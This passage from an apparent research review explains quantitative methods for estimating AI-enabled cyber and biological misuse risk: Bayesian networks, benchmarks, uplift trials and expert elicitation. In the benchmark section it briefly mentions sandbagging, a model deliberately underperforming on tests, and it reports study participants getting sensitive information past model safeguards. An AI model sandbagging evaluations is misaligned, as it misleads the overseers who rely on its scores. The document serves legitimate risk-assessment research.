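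The estimates also assume that defenders do not change their behaviour. The "current" AI in the estimates is now more than a year old, and models have improved so much since then that the figures for the hypothetical model probably describe the present better.

### Bayesian networks

The six-step method follows one type of attack at a time. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes modelling many influences together with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node is an uncertain variable, such as the strength of hospitals' defences. Arrows run from each variable to those that depend on it. Each node has a table with the probability of each of its possible states, given the states of the nodes that point to it.

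A network for the hospitals might have two nodes, one for defences and one for whether an attempt succeeds. Suppose half the hospitals have weak defences, and an attempt on them succeeds 30% of the time, compared with 3.6% at hospitals with strong defences. If the gangs spread their attempts evenly, the average success rate is 16.8%, as in the earlier calculation with AI.

An assessor can use the network to calculate things that can't be worked out from the average alone. If the government paid for improvements that reduced the share of weakly defended hospitals to 20%, the average chance of success would fall to 8.9% and the expected harm from $100.8m to about $53m. An assessor can also reason backwards from an attack's outcome to the hospital's defences. Once a hospital has suffered a successful attack, the probability that its defences are weak rises from 50% to 89%. If the hospital changes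 nothing, the next attempt on it has a 27% chance of success, because it faces the same defences as the first.

Assessors can fill in the tables with test results, records of past attacks and expert opinion, and update them as evidence arrives. One way to combine these sources is to treat an opinion as a small set of data. Suppose an expert puts the chance of success at weakly defended hospitals at 30%, and the assessor gives this opinion as much weight as ten observed attempts, so that it counts as three successes in ten. If records later show 12 successes in 20 real attempts, the combined estimate is 15 in 30, or 50%.

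*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* uses phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to steal information or money, to illustrate how an assessor would find variables for a larger network. The variables include how easily criminals can get a suitable model, how convincing its messages are and how well filters detect them. In one experiment the paper cites, 54% of people clicked on a link in messages that an AI system had researched and written, compared with about the same share for messages by human experts and 12% for ordinary phishing. A result like this could inform the node for how convincing the messages are. The network's final node would give the probability that the overall risk is low, medium, high or intolerable.

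The tables can quickly become unmanageable. In the phishing example, the variable for the increase in attacks due to AI has four possible states. If it depended on five other variables with four states each, its table would need 4⁵ = 1,024 rows, and somebody would have to justify the probabilities in every row. Under the proposal, researchers would therefore begin with small or medium-sized networks covering a few of the most important risks.

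A standard Bayesian network also allows no loops, as Jackson and colleagues point out, so following the arrows can never lead back to the starting node. Cybercrime has many loops. For example, successful attacks bring in money, which attracts more gangs. Their attacks persuade hospitals to buy better backups, which make later attacks less successful. An assessor can get around this by repeating the nodes for each month, so that this month's profits affect next month's number of gangs, but this requires many more estimates. The six-step method has a similar gap. Murray and colleagues say that more criminals would probably try an attack if its chance of success rose, but their calculation does not link the two.

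Murray and colleagues represent each scenario as a simple Bayesian network and run a Monte Carlo simulation on it, using experts' ranges where data is missing. The threshold proposal therefore draws too sharp a contrast when it presents Bayesian networks as an alternative to Monte Carlo simulation, which it says typically needs historical data. Murray and colleagues' networks calculate one total and are too simple for general backward reasoning, such as working out how likely one step was to succeed given that another did.

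Someone has to keep supplying each of these models with new evidence. *CENTRY* (2026) describes a probabilistic model that continually re-estimates risk while an AI system runs, based on how the system interacts with its surroundings. Such a model could help a hospital whose supplier changes the underlying AI model every month. Someone at the hospital would still have to define the harm and decide how much of it is acceptable.

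### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

All these calculations depend on choosing the right scenarios, and Wisakanto and colleagues put more of their effort into that choice. Their probabilistic risk assessment for AI adapts the approach of the Reactor Safety Study. Assessors find scenarios through the two-way search described earlier instead of starting from a list of familiar attacks. According to Jackson and colleagues, the result is a report card that gives risk levels for categories such as the system's capabilities and knowledge, and records the assumptions and uncertainties.

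The estimates are deliberately coarse. As Murray and colleagues describe it, Wisakanto and colleagues suggest calculating likelihood from three factors:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(someone misuses it, if it exists) × P(harm occurs, if someone misuses it)

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a new model can plan a working attack on hospital ventilators, a 6% chance that somebody would use it for such an attack within a year, and a 10% chance that the attempt would injure patients. The product is 0.003, or 3 in 1,000. Nobody could show that 6% is more accurate than 3% or 12%, but either would still put the result between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore report a wide likelihood band. They combine it with a severity band, ranging from marginal to globally catastrophic, to assign one of ten risk levels.

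Wide bands reflect how little anyone knows, but they can hide important changes. If each band covers a factor of ten, a 2.1-fold rise like the one in the hospital example would move an estimate into the next band only about one time in three. The three-factor formula can also hide changes, because it gives the probability that something happens at least once, not how often it happens. With 24 successful ransomware attacks a year, the probability of at least one is practically 100% with or without AI, so the likelihood would not change even though AI more than doubled the harm. The formula is more useful for disasters that have never happened, where a single occurrence is the main concern and there are no past cases from which to estimate the number of attackers or their success rate.

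The work involved also limits how many scenarios an organisation can estimate in detail. For one ransomware scenario, with ten uncertain quantities and five levels of AI, each specialist had to give 50 sets of estimates and then revise them. An assessor could use Wisakanto and colleagues' search and bands to find the few scenarios that matter most, and reserve the six-step method for those where a twofold difference in the estimate would change the decision.

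The experts at Jackson and colleagues' workshop increasingly agreed that assessors will need several models, because a model built to show whether a risk has crossed a limit may be a poor guide to which defence works best. Models that give different totals can still support the same decision. If one estimated the yearly harm from ransomware at $50m and another at $500m, but both showed that offline backups would prevent more of it than staff training, a health ministry would know to buy the backups first.

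## Where the inputs come from

In the ransomware calculation, AI raised a gang's chance of reaching a hospital's servers from 0.5 to 0.6. Those numbers were made up, and an assessor whose results might delay the release of a model needs better ones. Evidence for them can come from benchmark scores, trials that compare people with and without AI, records of past incidents, and the judgement of specialists. Murray and colleagues count the first three, along with red teaming, as possible key risk indicators. They need specialists whichever indicator they choose, because neither benchmark scores nor trial results measure successful attacks per year.

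### What a benchmark score shows

A benchmark has fixed tasks and marking, so testers can compare a new model's score with those of earlier models. Red-team exercises and trials give fuller evidence, as Murray and colleagues acknowledge, but they cost much more, and their results soon go out of date as better models replace the one tested.

Murray and colleagues left out benchmarks that use another AI system to mark the answers, since a change to that system would make old and new scores incomparable. They also avoided large sets of multiple-choice questions, because a specialist would struggle to say what 700 correct answers out of 1,000 mean for an attack. A specialist can say more about a gang whose AI can break into a particular test server.

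Even simple scores are less comparable than they look, because one tester may allow a model ten attempts at a task and another only one. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduces draft guidance for testers, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

A score also measures what a model did for its testers, but a gang member has to think of the right question, notice wrong answers, and use the advice to attack a hospital that is trying to stop them.

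A benchmark score will overstate a model's ability if the model's training data included the answers, and understate it if the testers used poor prompts or the model deliberately did badly (known as sandbagging). Murray and colleagues are more concerned about understated ability, because it would lower the estimates in every scenario. They expect that the probability of this error would matter more than any other number if they added it to their calculations.

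### From a score to a probability

Murray and colleagues have to rank a benchmark's tasks by difficulty before specialists can estimate the effect of a model that solves tasks up to a given level. For Cybench's hacking puzzles, they can use how long the fastest human team took. Where no such record exists, a language model ranks the tasks in three ways. It scores each task separately, then builds one ranking by repeatedly picking the easiest remaining task and another by repeatedly picking the hardest. Murray and colleagues combine the three rankings and report that the result agreed closely with rankings by human specialists.

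They then choose about five tasks spaced along the list and ask a question about each. In one example, specialists estimate how likely a criminal group would be to develop a certain type of malware if a given coding task were the hardest its AI model could solve. "Hardest" means the model solves this task and all easier ones more than nine times in ten, and usually fails at anything harder. The specialists also consider what else such a model could probably do, because few of the tasks closely match a step in a real attack.

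Suppose specialists gave these invented answers about the gangs that attack hospitals, using a benchmark of 40 tasks.

| Hardest task the model can solve | Chance of reaching the servers |
|---|---|
| 8th easiest | 0.50 |
| 16th | 0.54 |
| 24th | 0.60 |
| 32nd | 0.70 |
| 40th | 0.80 |

A new model that can solve tasks up to the 28th is halfway between two rows, so the assessor would estimate 0.65.

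A benchmark saturates when the best models solve nearly all of it. In the table, two models that can both solve the 40th task get the same estimate of 0.80, even if one can break into networks that the other cannot. The assessor then needs a harder benchmark, and the specialists have to answer new questions about its tasks.

More testing improves only the left-hand column. An assessor could run the benchmark a thousand times and become very sure that a model can solve the 32nd task, but would not learn whether 0.70 is the right probability to put beside it, because that number is an opinion about criminals.

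To save their specialists' time, Murray and colleagues use one benchmark for each quantity, since two benchmarks with five levels each would need 25 answers instead of five. They also don't ask how AI would change a step that already succeeds more than 85% of the time. This is reasonable for a single step, because even certain success would raise the total by less than 18%. But if an attack had five steps that each succeeded about 85% of the time, and AI made them all certain to succeed, the number of successful attacks would more than double.

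### Comparing people with and without AI

An uplift trial measures how much more people achieve with AI's help. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to work with or without AI, and give everyone the same tasks. If the volunteers chose, the people who picked AI might already be more skilled or determined. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so in a large enough trial a difference in success is good evidence of uplift. Both groups usually have internet access, so the baseline includes search engines and online videos.

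The uplift can be large for work done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) tested novices on eight sets of computer-based biology problems relevant to both medicine and weapons. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outperformed experts without AI on three of the four problem sets the experts had attempted.

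The AI models often did better alone than the novices using them, so a benchmark score would have overstated what these novices could get from the models. But nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

### The laboratory trial

Answering questions about biology is different from doing laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them access to a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They randomly assigned 77 participants to a group with AI and 76 to a group with only the internet. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous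 requests.

The participants attempted five tasks that stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many completed the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless type of virus used in gene therapy. They received only the goal of each task, so they had to work out the method themselves and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

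| Measure | With AI | Internet only | Ratio | *P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 | 0.759 |
| Growing cells, everyone | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | 0.059 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders | 79.7% (51 of 64) | 62.5% (40 of 64) | 1.28 | 0.025 |

The *P* in the last column is the probability of a result at least this favourable to AI if AI made no difference. By convention, researchers call a result significant when *P* is below 0.05. On the main measure, AI made no significant difference. The only significant result in the table leaves out people who missed many sessions and is one of several comparisons, so it is weaker evidence than it looks.

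However, the trial could have missed a real effect. Only nine people completed the core tasks, so the 95% interval for the ratio is wide, running from 0.24 to 2.62. AI could have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or raised it to more than two and a half times what it was without AI. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but the tasks were much harder than they expected. They calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have had about a 36% chance of detecting it. By the standard formula, reliably detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would take roughly 350 people in each group.

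Hong and colleagues then combined the evidence from all five tasks in a statistical model, which gave a ratio of 1.42 for a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that AI helps at least a little. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the planned one. They also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of those steps, more people reached the step with AI than without it. Among those who succeeded at growing cells, people with AI tended to do so about six days sooner. AI seems to have helped people get started and get further, even though almost nobody finished.

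The AI models helped less than their benchmark scores might suggest, partly because they made errors. When participants had to choose pieces of DNA, the models often gave them wrong sequences and materials, and a novice may not recognise such a mistake. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, perhaps because it is easier to learn how to handle cells by watching someone do it. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model. But the people who used AI most did no better at growing cells than the rest, so heavier use alone would probably not have changed the result.

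### What the trial means for later models

Hong and colleagues advise against using their result as a worst-case estimate. During the trial, OpenAI and Anthropic released new models, which the AI group could use only in the final weeks. The models people use now are far better than any available in the trial.

How much this matters depends on what held the novices back. A later model that gives correct DNA sequences would remove one of the main obstacles in the trial, and Hong and colleagues mention newer biology systems that make fewer such errors. A novice with shaky hands or poor sterile technique might gain less from better text answers than from a camera system that detects mistakes or from automated equipment. People are also getting better at using AI, and the participants had only four hours of training in it.

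The trial also covered only part of the path to a weapon. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and the materials, simplified some of the work, and did not ask anyone to combine the tasks into one project. An assessor could use the ratio of 1.42, with its wide interval, for the laboratory steps in a scenario, but would need other evidence for obtaining materials, avoiding detection and all the steps after the laboratory work.

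In November 2026, NIST published draft guidance for uplift studies, SP 2400-801, which it announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" is the US government's new term for AI. NIST is taking comments on the draft until 22 February. Common practices would be useful, because Zhang's ratio of 4.16 and Hong and colleagues' 1.42 are hard to compare. One is for accuracy on a computer and the other for success at a laboratory bench, and the participants used different models under different conditions. A health ministry that read only one of the studies would get a very different idea of what AI adds depending on which one it read.

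### What incident records leave out

Records of past attacks have an advantage over benchmarks and trials because the attackers and the damage are real. Murray and colleagues rely heavily on these records to estimate the baseline, but the records are much less useful for estimating uplift. Murray and colleagues consider reports of AI-related incidents too scarce for serious statistics, and point out that incidents involving old models may reveal little about new ones.

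The records are also incomplete. Suppose a database contains 100 attacks on hospitals one year and 150 the next. Attacks may have risen by half, or there may have been 500 in both years, with hospitals reporting 20% of them in the first year and 30% in the second, perhaps because of a new law. The reported cases may also differ from the rest. A hospital that has to cancel operations can't hide the attack, but one that pays the ransom may be able to. Estimates based on reported cases would then overstate the average damage per attack and understate the number of attacks.

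AI's contribution is the hardest thing to find in the records. In the worked example, gangs make 24 successful attacks a year without AI and 50.4 with it, so AI contributes 26.4. But if every gang uses AI, an accurate database would label all 50.4 as AI-assisted. Investigators may find that a gang used a chatbot to write its emails, but they can't rerun the attack without the chatbot, so no individual report would show whether the attack would have succeeded anyway.

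Comparing one year with the next does not solve this either, because AI models, attacks, defences and police work all change at the same time. Murray and colleagues say this makes it hard to attribute a change in attacks to a particular level of AI ability. They suggest that anyone who tries should keep a dated record of both the best downloadable models and the best models that companies keep on their own servers, since each kind allows different uses. Large technology companies and security firms see enough attacks that they might notice a sudden jump in one type of attack, or in how often one step of an attack succeeds.

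An absence of incidents is also evidence. Murray and colleagues note that the lack of biological attacks in recent years puts an upper limit on how often they happen. By the rule of three, 20 years without a certain kind of attack would put that limit at about 15% a year. That is too high to be reassuring, and it applies to years when attackers had no AI or much weaker AI.

### Asking experts in four steps

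Most of the numbers in a scenario therefore come from specialists, and the way an assessor asks for them matters. Murray and colleagues use a procedure called IDEA, whose letters stand for its four steps:

1. **Investigate.** Each specialist studies the scenario and the evidence alone, and gives estimates with written reasons.
2. **Discuss.** The group sees all the estimates and talks about the largest disagreements.
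3. **Estimate.** Each specialist gives a second set of estimates, which may be the same as the first.
4. **Aggregate.** The organisers combine the second estimates.

Everyone answers alone first, so a senior member can't set the number for the rest. The discussion may then show that two people understood a question differently. For instance, one might have assumed that reaching a hospital's servers includes reaching its backups. In Murray and colleagues' version, superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) question the specialists about their reasons. The group does not have to agree at the end.

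For each quantity, the specialist gives the lowest plausible, most likely and highest plausible values, and says how confident they are, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between the lowest and highest. The confidence level matters because people mean different things by "plausible". Suppose two specialists both say that the gangs' chance of reaching the servers is between 0.5 and 0.7. If the first is 90% confident and the second is 60% confident, the organisers should use a wider range of possible values for the second.

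These questions are meant to reduce overconfidence, but it is hard to check whether they do. When a well-calibrated specialist gives ranges with 80% confidence, about 80% of those ranges contain the true value. Organisers can have specialists practise on questions with known answers, and Murray and colleagues include some simple exercises of that kind. But nobody will ever learn the true value for a gang using a hypothetical model that can solve exactly 32 tasks. Jackson and colleagues list the difficulty of getting well-calibrated estimates from experts as a limitation of Bayesian networks, which need a great many such estimates.

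The laboratory trial is a rare chance to compare such forecasts with a result. Specialists and superforecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, but the actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. They had expected AI to more than double the success rate. Growing cells, which was supposed to depend on skills that people learn from a teacher, proved much easier than expected. With only one trial and so few successes, AI's true effect remains uncertain, but the result is a reason to be careful with an expert's guess about how much AI helps.

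The procedure is also slow. One scenario can take up to a month of part-time work from people who know both AI and a threat such as ransomware, and few people have that expertise.

### Language models as extra estimators

The language model that made the estimates for all nine cyberattack scenarios answers the same kinds of questions. It first analyses a benchmark task and what solving it would imply about an AI system's other abilities. It then suggests a range, checks for signs of overconfidence, and gives a final probability with a short explanation. Its instructions include a statement that it has been overconfident in the past. Murray and colleagues average its answers across five roles, one of which is a specialist who leads simulated attacks on large companies.

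They tested the method in several ways. The model's answers reflected how long human teams had needed for the hacking puzzles, rose with the difficulty of the benchmark, and changed sensibly when the attacker or the defender became stronger. The answers also closely matched the trends and reasoning of one of two groups of human experts. The model's uplift estimates from two benchmarks of similar abilities differed by at most 3.6 percentage points.

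These tests show that the answers are consistent, which is necessary for accuracy but doesn't guarantee it. Averaging the answers of five simulated specialists removes some random variation, but they all come from the same language model, so the average keeps any mistake they share. In the cyber study, simulated and human specialists agreed fairly well about probabilities but much less about quantities such as the number of gangs. A cautious assessor might use a language model for a first pass over many scenarios, then ask human specialists about those where its answers would change a decision.

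### A check with falsified estimates

Murray and colleagues also ask outside specialists to review their baseline estimates. To test whether a reviewer would catch errors rather than approve everything, they gave a cybersecurity expert a ransomware scenario with twelve probabilities. They had replaced three of these with false values and rewritten the reasons to match.

| Step in the attack | Original estimate | False estimate | Reviewer's response |
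|---|---|---|---|
| Running malicious code | 50% | 85% | Probably a little high; suggested about 60% |
| Gaining an administrator's powers | 70% | 90% | A little high |
| Collecting the victim's data | 90% | 25% | Unlikely to be a significant obstacle |

The reviewer objected to all three false estimates. This is encouraging, but weak evidence that the review process works. The test involved only one reviewer, who knew that some values might be false. Someone who objected to half of all estimates at random would catch all three one time in eight. The published comments cover only the false estimates, so readers can't tell how often the reviewer objected to genuine ones.

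The false values were also 20 to 65 percentage points away from the originals. Smaller errors would be harder to spot and could still matter. If an attack had nine steps and each estimate was a tenth too high, the calculated chance of success would be 2.4 times the true one.

Both the original and the rewritten reasons for the estimate for running malicious code mention that 6% of a security company's alerts concerned suspicious scripts. The original includes this among the evidence for 50%. The rewritten version treats it as a sign that such scripts are hard to notice, which supports the false estimate of 85%. If the same fact can support both numbers, a written reason provides little protection against a bad estimate. Murray and colleagues had marked the source material for all three steps as weak.

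### One question or many

There is a case for skipping the small steps. An assessor could describe a new model to specialists in detail, including everything testers have seen it do, and ask how much damage it would cause in a year. A good specialist would allow for feedback loops the formula leaves out, such as profits attracting more gangs and losses leading to better defences. Precise estimates of the small steps help little if the formula that combines them omits the most important effect.

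Narrow questions can also hide disagreement. Suppose two specialists accept every number in the worked example, so the formula gives $100.8m a year for both. If asked directly for the annual total, one might say $40m, because hospitals would buy offline backups after the first few attacks, and the other $500m, because news of easy money would spread.

Murray and colleagues accept part of this. They say experts can often answer a broad question using knowledge they could not easily put into words, which may cover routes a detailed model misses. They don't divide a step further where good data exists on its outcome.

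Their main reply is that a specialist answering a broad question has to consider many factors at once, which reduces accuracy. Separate estimates, unlike a single total, also show a ministry which defence would help most and which uncertain number most needs more research. If two specialists give different totals, nobody knows whether they disagree about AI or were imagining different attacks.

The reply defends the usefulness of detailed risk models better than their accuracy. Such a model can help a ministry choose between defences even if its total is wrong, but a government deciding whether to allow an AI model's release needs the total to be roughly right. Nobody has yet compared the two approaches on the same AI scenarios to see which came closer to what happened.

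Until somebody does, an assessor can ask for both and use each to check the other. The specialist who said $500m is implying 250 successful attacks at $2m each. At a success rate of 16.8%, that would take almost 1,500 attempts, five times as many as in the worked example. The assessor can ask whether the specialist meant that. The specialist may lower the total or explain why so many more gangs would join in, in which case the number of gangs in the formula needs to change.

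## How far the numbers can be trusted

A figure such as $100.8m a year is useful only to someone who has some idea how wrong it could be. Critics of quantification have several reasons for thinking it could be very wrong. Some apply to ransomware, and others mainly to catastrophes that have never happened.

### Events without precedent

The most extreme estimate in the field is the probability that AI will cause human extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that a forecaster could justify such a number by counting similar past events, as car insurers do, or by calculating it from a trusted theory. For asteroids, scientists do both. They estimate how often large impacts happen from thousands of observed small ones, and they use physics to calculate how large an impact would ruin agriculture worldwide. Extinction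 through AI has no similar past events, and nobody has a theory from which to calculate its probability. Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers" because they rest only on the forecaster's judgement.

These estimates vary widely. In a 2022 tournament, specialists and superforecasters spent months trying to change each other's minds about threats to humanity. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, and a quarter said 0.25% or less.

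Narayanan and Kapoor show that comparing forecasters' records on other questions is not a reliable way to decide whose estimates of rare events to trust. If two forecasters knew the true probability of every event, but one never gave a probability below 1%, even for an event with a one-in-a-million chance, their scores would be almost identical. Telling them apart reliably would take about 100 million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

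Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, draws on engineering to reply that a disaster that has never happened still consists of smaller events, and there may be evidence about those. In 1993, Paté-Cornell and a colleague published an estimate of how likely the US space shuttle was to break up because of damage to its heat shield, which had about 25,000 tiles. No shuttle had ever been lost this way. They combined evidence on how much debris hit each area, how hot it became, whether one missing tile would lead to the loss of its neighbours, and what equipment lay underneath. They estimated the probability at about 1 in 1,000 per mission and mapped the tiles that mattered most. One reviewer rejected the study for lacking "data", meaning records of missions that had failed because of the tiles.

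The study considered attaching the insulation on the external fuel tank more securely, so that pieces would not come off and hit the tiles. NASA did not make that change. In 2003 a piece of the insulation struck the left wing of the shuttle *Columbia*, which broke apart on re-entry, killing everyone on board. One accident cannot confirm the figure of 1 in 1,000, but the study had identified the insulation as a weakness ten years earlier.

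Ransomware is like the shuttle in this respect, because there are records of gangs, stolen passwords and failed backups. Extinction is much less like the shuttle. The main unknowns are whether anyone will develop superintelligent AI and whether people will lose control of it, and dividing these into smaller questions produces no records. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore accept forecasts of AI test results and economic effects, but object to using extinction probabilities to justify policies such as restrictions on AI development.

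Some of the tournament's shorter-term questions now have answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) checked 38 of them in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. AI reached a gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and specialists had given 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for specialists. Narayanan and Kapoor had advised anyone who used the extinction estimates to prefer the superforecasters' numbers, and these results make that advice look weaker for AI.

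The institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the short-term questions and their views on long-term risks, so the results do not show whose extinction estimate to believe. People who underestimated how fast models improve have also not necessarily underestimated the chance that they will kill everyone.

For governments that can't trust any of the estimates, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible. A reader commented on their essay that the uncertainty means the risk could also be high, so governments should check that their policies would help in that case too. This is a good point, especially since Narayanan and Kapoor make an estimate of their own, without a number, when they say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk.

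### Missing scenarios

Every list of scenarios is incomplete, as Kaplan and Garrick admitted when they added a row called "other". Jackson and colleagues conclude that many current estimates may in effect be lower bounds. A lower bound can show that a risk is too high but not that it is low enough. If the scenarios an assessor has modelled add up to $500m a year, the risk exceeds a government's limit of $300m, but the omitted scenarios could also push it past a limit of $1bn.

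Adding up the estimates for the listed scenarios gives a lower bound only if those estimates are not too high themselves. The upper end of Murray and colleagues' range for a single ransomware scenario was hard to believe, and a sum of such figures would not be a lower bound.

More research can increase uncertainty. Paté-Cornell notes that an investigation may uncover a scenario nobody had imagined, which widens the range of possible losses. Replacing numbers with words like "moderate" would not help, because a verbal rating is also based only on the scenarios the assessor thought of.

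### Software that fails the same way every time

Khlaaf objects to fault trees because software does not break at random as hardware does, and the same objection applies to any failure rate borrowed from hardware. Khlaaf considers it "technically infeasible" to measure software safety through random failures, and thinks that trying to do so distracts engineers from the design errors they should be looking for.

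However, the situation that triggers a non-random failure may itself be random. Suppose the hospital's medicines assistant always gives a dangerous answer to a certain phrase, and 1 patient in 5,000 uses that phrase. With 160,000 conversations a year, the hospital should expect 32 dangerous answers a year. It can estimate this rate from a sample of conversations without knowing anything about the flaw. Khlaaf's own example of a biased language model includes a range for its likelihood.

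The objection is much stronger against multiplying such rates, because failures can share a cause. If the hospital uses a second copy of the same model to check the first, both copies will probably fail on the same phrase, so the rate stays at 1 in 5,000 instead of falling to 1 in 25 million. An AI system's failure rate is therefore reasonable to use if somebody has measured it on the current version with real users, but not if it comes from treating the model like a part that wears out.

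### Steps that succeed together

The copied model is an example of a wider problem. Suppose an attack has three steps, each with a 0.1 chance of success. If the steps are independent, the chance that all three succeed is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

Now suppose that all three steps depend on whether the attacker's AI model can write reliable code, so that they all succeed if it can and all fail if it can't. Each step still has a 0.1 chance of success, but the chance that all three succeed is now also 0.1, a hundred times higher than if the steps were independent. An assessor who knew only the three separate probabilities could not tell which answer was right.

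Conditional probabilities, like those in the ransomware calculation, account for dependence between steps. If success at the first step raises the chance of each later step to 0.5, the chance of complete success is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025. Dependence can also lower this chance. If the first step always alerted the defenders, who then blocked the attack, it would be zero.

Conditional probabilities solve the problem within one attack, as long as the specialists who estimate them really imagine an attacker who has already got that far. But errors in the estimates can also go together. Suppose a new model gives attackers either a 0.1 or a 0.5 chance at each step, and nobody knows which. If both are equally likely and the three steps are unrelated, the average chance of complete success is 0.3³ = 0.027. If the model is either good at all three steps or bad at all three, the average is

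(0.001 + 0.125) ÷ 2 = 0.063

This is more than twice as high. Jackson and colleagues think AI abilities tend to improve together, so a model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. They say most current risk models assume independence, and that this is rarely justified.

Estimating the correlations soon becomes a large task as the number of quantities grows. With *n* quantities there are *n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2 correlations between pairs, so five quantities have 10 and ten quantities, as in Murray and colleagues' ransomware scenario, have 45. Specialists who find it hard to estimate ten numbers are unlikely to do well with another 45, and Jackson and colleagues warn that uncertainty about the extra numbers may defeat the purpose of adding them.

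The difficulty of estimating correlations between steps is a good reason to build models with fewer quantities. An assessor can also do the calculation twice, first assuming that the steps are independent and then assuming that they succeed or fail together. If the results are 0.001 and 0.1, for example, and a government would make the same decision at either probability, the assessor doesn't need to estimate the correlations.

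### Averages that depend on rare disasters

Suppose cyberattacks on a country's hospitals cost $10m in 99 years out of 100. In the remaining year, an attack disables a system that all the hospitals share and costs $10bn. The average is about $110m a year, of which the disaster accounts for $100m. Ten years of records would have a 90% chance of containing no such disaster. If the disaster instead happens once in 300 years, the average falls to about $43m, and nobody could tell from ten years of records which average was right.

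Bates warns in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* that an average probability is misleading when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is either 0.1% or 10%, and both seem equally likely. The average is about 5%, which matches neither possibility, and nearly all of it comes from the higher one. The average is still the right number for someone buying insurance at a fair price. Someone deciding what to research should look at the two possibilities instead, because finding out which is true would be very valuable.

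Paté-Cornell argues that an average loss is not enough, particularly for people who care more about extreme losses. She wants assessors to report the probability of exceeding each level of loss, and to leave out a rare but grave event only by deliberate and explicit decision. This shows the risk of extreme losses that an average can hide, but assessors still have to estimate how rare a disaster is, often without having seen one.

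### More precise than it deserves

Touzet and colleagues, who favour quantification, warn of "quantitative bias", the tendency to give numbers too much weight, especially when they look precise. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a cycle in which experts turn vague fears into numbers and policymakers turn the numbers back into vague fears. Their example is Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself an AI optimist because she put the probability of doom at only 15%. They would call someone an optimist only if that person's estimate were about a thousand times lower.

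Adding detail to a risk model can make its estimates less trustworthy. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop doubted that the available data justified complicated models, which can look accurate while depending heavily on poorly supported assumptions.

An assessor can easily avoid some of this by rounding $100.8m to $100m, saying that the true figure could be several times higher or lower, and explaining where each input came from. Narayanan and Kapoor also ask forecasters to explain their methods and evidence. A newspaper could still print only the middle number. But calling the risk "low" can mislead too, because a reader who would have objected to a 5% chance may not realise that the assessor meant 5%.

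### What numbers do better than words

Paté-Cornell argues that verbal ratings mix facts with preferences. If an adviser tells the hospital's director that the assistant's risk is "small", the adviser may mean that errors are rare, that injuries are mild, or that the convenience is worth a few injuries. The director should decide whether it is worth them, and an estimate of how many patients the assistant will injure in a year leaves that decision to the director.

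Describing risks in words also makes it hard to compare them or to account for failures that happen together. In a study of anaesthesia, Paté-Cornell and colleagues found that drug and alcohol abuse among anaesthetists, which hospitals had worried about most, contributed little to patients' risk. Ordinary problems such as distraction and lack of competence contributed much more. The study estimated that formal recertification would reduce the risk of an accident by 23% to 29%, simulator training by 16%, better supervision of trainees by 14% and shorter hours by 6%. These percentages are uncertain because they relied partly on expert opinion, but a hospital that had only rated each problem "serious" would not have known which measure to pay for first.

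Advocates also point out that a numerical estimate can turn out to be wrong, while almost any result is compatible with "a moderate risk". Touzet and colleagues want assessors to improve their estimates by comparing them with incident records and trials. This works well for common events, but rare ones take much longer to check. To support a claim that a type of accident happens less than once in 1,000 years, the rule of three requires about 3,000 years of operation without such an accident. A regulator could get this much data from 3,000 hospitals in one year, but only if the hospitals fail independently, and those that use the same AI model may not.

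Building a risk model can help before anyone enters a figure. Jackson and colleagues say that it clarifies assumptions, reveals gaps in the evidence and shows which steps in an attack are bottlenecks. The hospital's staff could have noticed from a drawing alone that the pharmacist and the assistant relied on the same drug reference. They could reasonably stop at the drawing if the hospital could afford to fix every weakness it found, but if it can afford to fix only one, it needs some idea of how large each risk is.

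Paté-Cornell accepts that a verbal assessment is often unavoidable in an emergency and is fine when the right response seems obvious. For example, people can decide that a hospital should have a backup without estimating a probability.

### Checking an estimate before the disaster

Analysts usually validate a risk model by comparing its predictions with what happened. For example, they can check a flood model against a century of flood records. Jackson and colleagues explain that this is difficult for catastrophic AI risks because nobody can show that a model is accurate without observing the outcomes it is meant to prevent.

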